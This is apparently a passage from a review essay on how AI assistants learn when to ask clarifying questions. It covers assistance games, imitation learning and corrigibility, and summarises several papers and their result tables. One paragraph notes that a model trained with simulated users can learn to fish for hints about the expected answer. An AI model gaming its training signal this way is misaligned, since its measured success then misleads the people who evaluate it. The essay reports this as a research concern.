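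Shah makes the general point in a comment about assistance games and deep learning. The comment probably dates from mid-2022, a few months before the workshop, and is not about this paper. Shah describes deep learning as a search for a program that performs well on the training objective. To get the safety benefits of assistance, the search would have to find a program that itself maintains uncertainty about what people want and reduces it by observing them. But training only constrains what the program does on the training inputs, and many programs would behave the same way there, "some of which reason in a CIRL-like way and some of which don't".

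The objection applies to reinforcement learning with neural networks as well as to imitation. A network that earns a high reward in an assistance game might have learned to reason about the human's wishes, or just habits that happen to work in that game. Designers in the early gridworld research used exact POMDP solvers, so they knew the agent was reasoning from a belief about the human's reward because they had programmed it to. Methods that represent uncertainty explicitly keep some of that advantage.

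The fine-tuned GPT-3 may have represented several meanings of a vague question internally, but the experiment was not designed to test this. One test would be to keep a request's wording the same and vary how serious a mistake would be. An agent that reasons as the theory describes should ask more often when a mistake would be more serious, whereas a clone would do so only if it had learned this from its examples. All wrong answers count equally in AmbigQA, so it can't be used to tell the two apart. Each conversation also ends when the model answers, and the user never objects, changes the request or tells the model to stop. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about corrigibility.

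Another argument for the safety of a cloned assistant does not depend on uncertainty. Good human assistants usually stop when their employer tells them to, so a model that imitates them closely might stop too, whatever the internal reason. That would be enough for many purposes. But the evidence for it would have to come from examples and tests of people interrupting the model, and would be weakest in situations unlike the examples. The off-switch theorem could not supply the missing evidence, because it is about agents that calculate expected value.

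### Choosing an interaction to teach

Imitation is also more flexible than assistance because it can teach any interaction protocol that people can demonstrate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggested looking for protocols that lead to safe and useful behaviour, are easy to learn robustly, and could help researchers "bootstrap" further alignment.

This may be a better basis for a safety case than the claim that a cloned model inherits the properties of an assistive agent. If stopping on command is important, designers could demonstrate it directly instead of hoping it follows from uncertainty. They could also teach a model to ask before doing anything irreversible, even when the instruction seems clear. Neither would meet Carey's standard of a small, separately verified module, since both behaviours would depend on the same network as everything else the model does. But designers could test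 either behaviour without first settling how the model reasons.

The paper names no protocol beyond clarification, and does not test whether clarification is easy to learn robustly or helps with later alignment research. The results on robustness are discouraging, because the main model missed nearly half of the vague questions even though they came from the same dataset as its training examples. The suggested extensions, such as several rounds of questions or a coding model that asks about unclear instructions, are mostly larger versions of the same protocol. The paper also proposes training a reward model to rank how well an assistant finds out and satisfies people's preferences. This would bring back a learned specification of good behaviour, which could be wrong.

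### Whether companies would have done it anyway

At the end of the X-risk sheet, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger question their own contribution. A model that asks what people mean is a better product, so companies might train one even if they had no interest in safety. They also acknowledge that making models more useful could attract more money to build more capable ones. They answer that demonstrating simple safety techniques early lets the field build on them sooner. They also see value in drawing the connection to assistance and in directing researchers towards interaction protocols.

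The first part of that answer depends on how soon companies would have acted, and commercial incentives seem to have been weaker here than Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger feared. Su and Cardie found that later chat models seldom ask about ambiguous questions, which suggests that usefulness alone did not make asking routine. Companies may have had good reasons for this, since a chat model can also cover several meanings in one long answer, and users may prefer that to being asked a question.

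## Other ways to teach a model when to ask

The fine-tuned GPT-3 learned when to ask by imitating examples. An assistant can also decide by comparing the expected scores of asking and answering. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, and let m be the probability of the less likely one. As before, a right answer scores 1 and asking subtracts κ. An assistant that answers at once should assume the likelier meaning, and will be right with probability 1 − m. If it knows the right answer for each meaning and the user's reply settles which one is meant, asking first scores 1 − κ, so it should ask whenever m is greater than κ.

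With κ = 0.2, asking is worth 0.8. If the two meanings have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, answering at once is worth 0.9, so the assistant should answer. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, answering at once is worth 0.6, so it should ask. A cloned model doesn't compare these values, and would ask about both requests if its labellers had.

### Ranking questions by the answers they lead to

Developers usually refine chat models by having people compare replies, then training the model towards the replies people prefer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this discourages models from asking questions. These people judge a single turn, and a complete answer based on a guess can look better than a question whose benefit comes later.

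Results from Su and Cardie fit this explanation. When they asked models to judge whether AmbigQA questions were ambiguous, most models recognised well over half of the ambiguous ones, but the same models hardly ever asked for clarification when answering. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so this result overstates how well they could tell the two apart. When given relevant Wikipedia passages, they answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less often.

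Zhang and colleagues did something similar to the reward-model training that Krasheninnikov and colleagues had proposed, but scored the outcomes of AmbigQA conversations directly. They began with imitation. GPT-4 wrote clarifying questions for 8,000 ambiguous queries, and three small open models learned to produce similar ones. A second stage used about 65,000 other queries and worked as follows:

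1. The model writes six candidate clarifying questions.
2. Several simulated users, each with a different accepted answer in mind, reply to every candidate.
3. Another model reads each exchange and gives an answer.
4. Each candidate's score is the share of simulated users who received the answer they expected.
5. The first model trains on pairs of candidates, becoming more likely to write the higher-scoring one and less likely to write the other.

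Suppose two users ask who the highest-paid football player is, and one means soccer while the other means American football. If the model asks which sport they mean, it can then answer both correctly, for a score of 1. If it asks which year, it still has to guess the sport, so it will probably satisfy at most one user.

The table gives the results for Llama 3, the strongest of the three models. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the expected answers that the model gives.

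| Version of Llama 3 | Share of queries it asks about | F1, ambiguous | F1, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0% | 19.2 | 31.2 |
| Always asks, after imitation | 100% | 26.5 | 37.6 |
| Always asks, after training on an ordinary reward model's rankings | 100% | 26.7 | 36.2 |
| Always asks, after training on outcomes | 100% | 31.7 | 42.9 |
| Chooses, after imitation | 40% | 23.5 | 35.3 |
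| Chooses, after training on outcomes | 57% | 25.1 | 35.2 |

The direct model's score is limited because it gives one answer to ambiguous queries that have several, but letting it give as many answers as expected only raised its F1 to 20.2. The ordinary reward model is a more useful comparison because it ranked the same kind of candidates but was trained on comparisons of single replies. Training on its rankings did barely better than imitation on ambiguous queries. Most of the later gain therefore came from judging questions by their outcomes.

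The models learned what to ask much better than when to ask. When Llama 3 could either ask or answer, its choices matched AmbigQA's labels 54.0% of the time, compared with 51.1% for random choices with the same overall rate of asking. The labels are an imperfect standard, because asking doesn't help when the model couldn't answer correctly even after clarification. A separate Llama 2 classifier, trained to predict whether a question was ambiguous, matched the labels more often than the outcome-trained Llama 2 (59.0% against 53.7%) but led to slightly worse answers. Even so, replacing the outcome-trained Llama 2's choices with random ones reduced its F1 by less than one point.

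The 2022 model seems far more selective, but recognising annotators' rewrites may have helped it, whereas the unambiguous queries here were ordinary searches.

### Hints from simulated users

Asking also improved answers to unambiguous queries, raising Llama 3's F1 from 31.2 to 42.9. But in the 2022 experiment, forcing the model to ask about clear questions made it less accurate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the user's meaning is clear. The improvement they found could also have come from hints given by the simulated users.

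In the 2022 paper, the simulated user saw the question the person really meant. In Zhang and colleagues' later evaluation, GPT-4 played the user and saw the expected answer. They told it not to reveal this answer and counted any reply that contained it as a failure, but a reply can still give away part of it. One query was about when the film *Sea of Monsters* came out. A model that answered directly gave a date in 2010. The model that could ask offered a choice between a film released in 2013 and one released in 2022, the simulated user picked 2013, and the model correctly answered 7 August 2013. A real person asking for the release date might not have known the year.

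For another query, about the number of islands in the Federated States of Micronesia, the simulated user specified "all the islands and islets", which closely matches the accepted answer, "607 islands and islet". Hints do not explain every success, since in an example about the film *God's Not Dead 3*, the model's answer changed from wrong to right even though the reply did not point to the date. The paper does not estimate how much of the overall gain came from hints.

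Hints are a bigger problem during training, because a model can learn to fish for them. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, therefore trained with a strict simulated user that gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. Their reward for a clarifying question Q and its reply A is

R = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)],

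where x is the conversation so far, G is a written statement of the user's true goal and L is its length in tokens (words or parts of words). The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal more probable in the model's estimation, and zero if the model asks nothing.

They used this reward to train a small model that asks questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. The agent's average success rate was 15.4% without clarification and 17.8% with the trained model, which asked 1.3 questions per task. The untrained model asked 4.2 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate, to 14.9%. The improvement from training amounts to only three or four more successes than without clarification, because there were just 165 test tasks. The drop in needless questions is the clearer result.

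### Estimating the value of a question before asking

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, leave the language model unchanged and have it estimate during the conversation whether a question is worth asking. Their method, REVOIR, treats the conversation as an assistance game. The hidden parameter θ is a plain-language description of what the user wants, and the shared reward is the value of the final result minus penalties for things such as the user's effort in reading questions and writing replies. Users can set these penalties, whereas in the 2022 paper the mix of training examples unintentionally set the penalty for asking. Neither Nguyen-Hien and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues cite the 2022 paper, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

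Solving the full game would mean considering every possible conversation, so REVOIR looks only a short way ahead. At each turn, it goes through four steps:

1. A language model proposes several things the user might want and rates how well each fits the conversation. The ratings, rescaled to add up to one, serve as the assistant's belief.
2. It drafts an answer and rates how well that answer would serve each possible aim. The average of these ratings, weighted by the belief, minus any costs, is the value of acting.
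3. It drafts several clarifying questions. For each question and each possible aim, it simulates the user's reply, updates the belief, drafts a new answer and rates it. The weighted average minus the cost of the exchange is the value of asking.
4. It asks the best question if the value of asking is higher than the value of acting. Otherwise, it acts.

With accurate estimates, REVOIR would answer the 0.9/0.1 request above and ask about the 0.6/0.4 one. It can also take into account that users may correct a wrong answer. Suppose a correction carries a penalty of 0.2, the same as a question, and always leads to the right answer. For the 0.6/0.4 request, answering at once is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, while asking is still worth 0.8. Guessing may therefore be sensible for a chat assistant, but it is dangerous for an agent whose mistakes nobody can undo.

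Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR did adjust in this way on ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. With a small Llama model and a generous allowance for long messages, it asked an average of 5.6 questions when its first answer was final. When users could correct it, the average conversation had 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections. Uncertainty about the user's meaning is harmless when every likely meaning has the same answer. A variant that tried only to reduce uncertainty asked as many as nine questions when answers were final, but its answers were no better.

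They also tested REVOIR on simulated breakfast tasks, in which an assistant cooks for someone with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. The ranges in the table cover both simulated people whose preferences the developers could use as examples or training data and new simulated people.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28–29% | 0 |
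| Fine-tuned to ask | 43–44% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 51–52% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, without example preferences | 50–52% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, with example preferences | 56–59% | about 2 |
| Knows the preferences from the start | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR outperformed the fine-tuned assistant with about a fifth of the questions. The result depended heavily on how REVOIR represented its beliefs. The version in the table estimates the probability of each preference separately. Without examples, a version that considered complete sets of preferences satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, no better than ordinary prompting. In these tasks, REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so it could not plan like the pie-baking robot, which makes the crust before asking about the filling.

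REVOIR partly addresses Shah's objection to imitation, because its decision to ask depends on an explicit estimate of what the user wants. But that estimate still comes from a language model and could be badly wrong. The extra simulation also takes a lot of compute. With the small Llama model, the REVOIR setting that used the fewest tokens still used about four times as many as a standard prompting method. It gave answers of similar quality and asked half as many questions.

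Letting a model reason for longer did not have the same effect. As Nguyen-Hien and colleagues increased GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort, it asked for fewer clarifications, and its answers did not steadily improve. They found similar trends in other reasoning models, which seemed to use the extra effort for improving their answers rather than checking whether they needed more information.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did well without asking anything. It often listed the answers to several possible meanings of a question. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, for example, it gave the answer for each film and television version. With reasoning set above its minimum, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that could ask. The scoring did not penalise length, so this does not show that people would prefer a list to a short question.

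These experiments used simulated users too. Nine people judged whether the last answer in a sample of the question-answering conversations would have satisfied the user, and they agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. The simulated user was stricter, and people would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. This may have made clarification look more necessary than it would be with real users.

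### Training an assistant by search

REVOIR considers only the next exchange, but *AssistanceZero* trains a Minecraft assistant to look further ahead as it helps someone build a house whose plan it can't see. A neural network makes predictions, including which blocks belong where. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate sequences of moves, and the network learns to choose the moves that the search favours. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses about the house were usually wrong and reduced its reward.

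With a simulated partner, the trained assistant built about 26% of the house and saved the partner about 65 of 245 building actions. An assistant trained by imitation built 3% and saved about four actions. Real players rated the first assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, compared with 1.7 for the one trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. The second assistant had few examples of helping to learn from, because the researchers recorded only 18 sessions and a human assistant took part in half of them. More recordings might have narrowed the gap.

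The assistant cannot ask questions in words. It learns by watching the player. For example, when a player breaks one block of a wall that is too tall, it removes the rest of the extra blocks. *AssistanceZero* also outlines a version for language models, which the researchers left to future work. Messages would replace building moves, one model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The trained Minecraft assistant performed just as well with the search switched off, which suggests that a language model might learn from planning without simulating possible conversations every time someone uses it.

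### How current assistants handle ambiguous requests

Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on vague requests for help with shopping, professional work and coding. A simulated user might begin with "I need something to keep him busy" when the hidden task is to buy a particular toy excavator. The assistant can talk to the user for up to 15 turns and decides when to start the task. It then ranks 15 possible tasks, so a random guess would put the right one first 6.7% of the time.

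On average, the models ranked the right task first in 22% of shopping cases, 28% of professional cases and 32% of coding cases. GPT-5.4 typically started after one or two turns and identified 13%, 22% and 25% of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better at coding, with 61%. The smallest Qwen model tested took six to nine turns but identified only 16% of the shopping tasks, so longer conversations did not guarantee success. Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and newer models have since appeared, so the results may not describe the best assistants now available.

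They also asked 50 people to play the assistant in an easier shopping test with more specific requests. People identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median one. The test covered only five products, and people's lead over the best model is little more than one standard error, so it could be due to chance. A follow-up gives stronger evidence that the models could work out what the user wanted from a good conversation but were poor at conducting one. When the models read the conversations that people had conducted, their median score rose from 25% to 49.5%. In a separate check, replacing the simulated user with real people made little difference to the models' scores, at least for these more specific requests.

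Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Qwen model on shopping conversations. Its success rate on vague requests rose from 15% to 20% after imitation and to 24% after reinforcement learning, though the difference in success rate between the two methods is close to the margin of error. The share of conversations in which the model was confident but wrong fell from 53% to 31% after imitation and to 19% after reinforcement learning.
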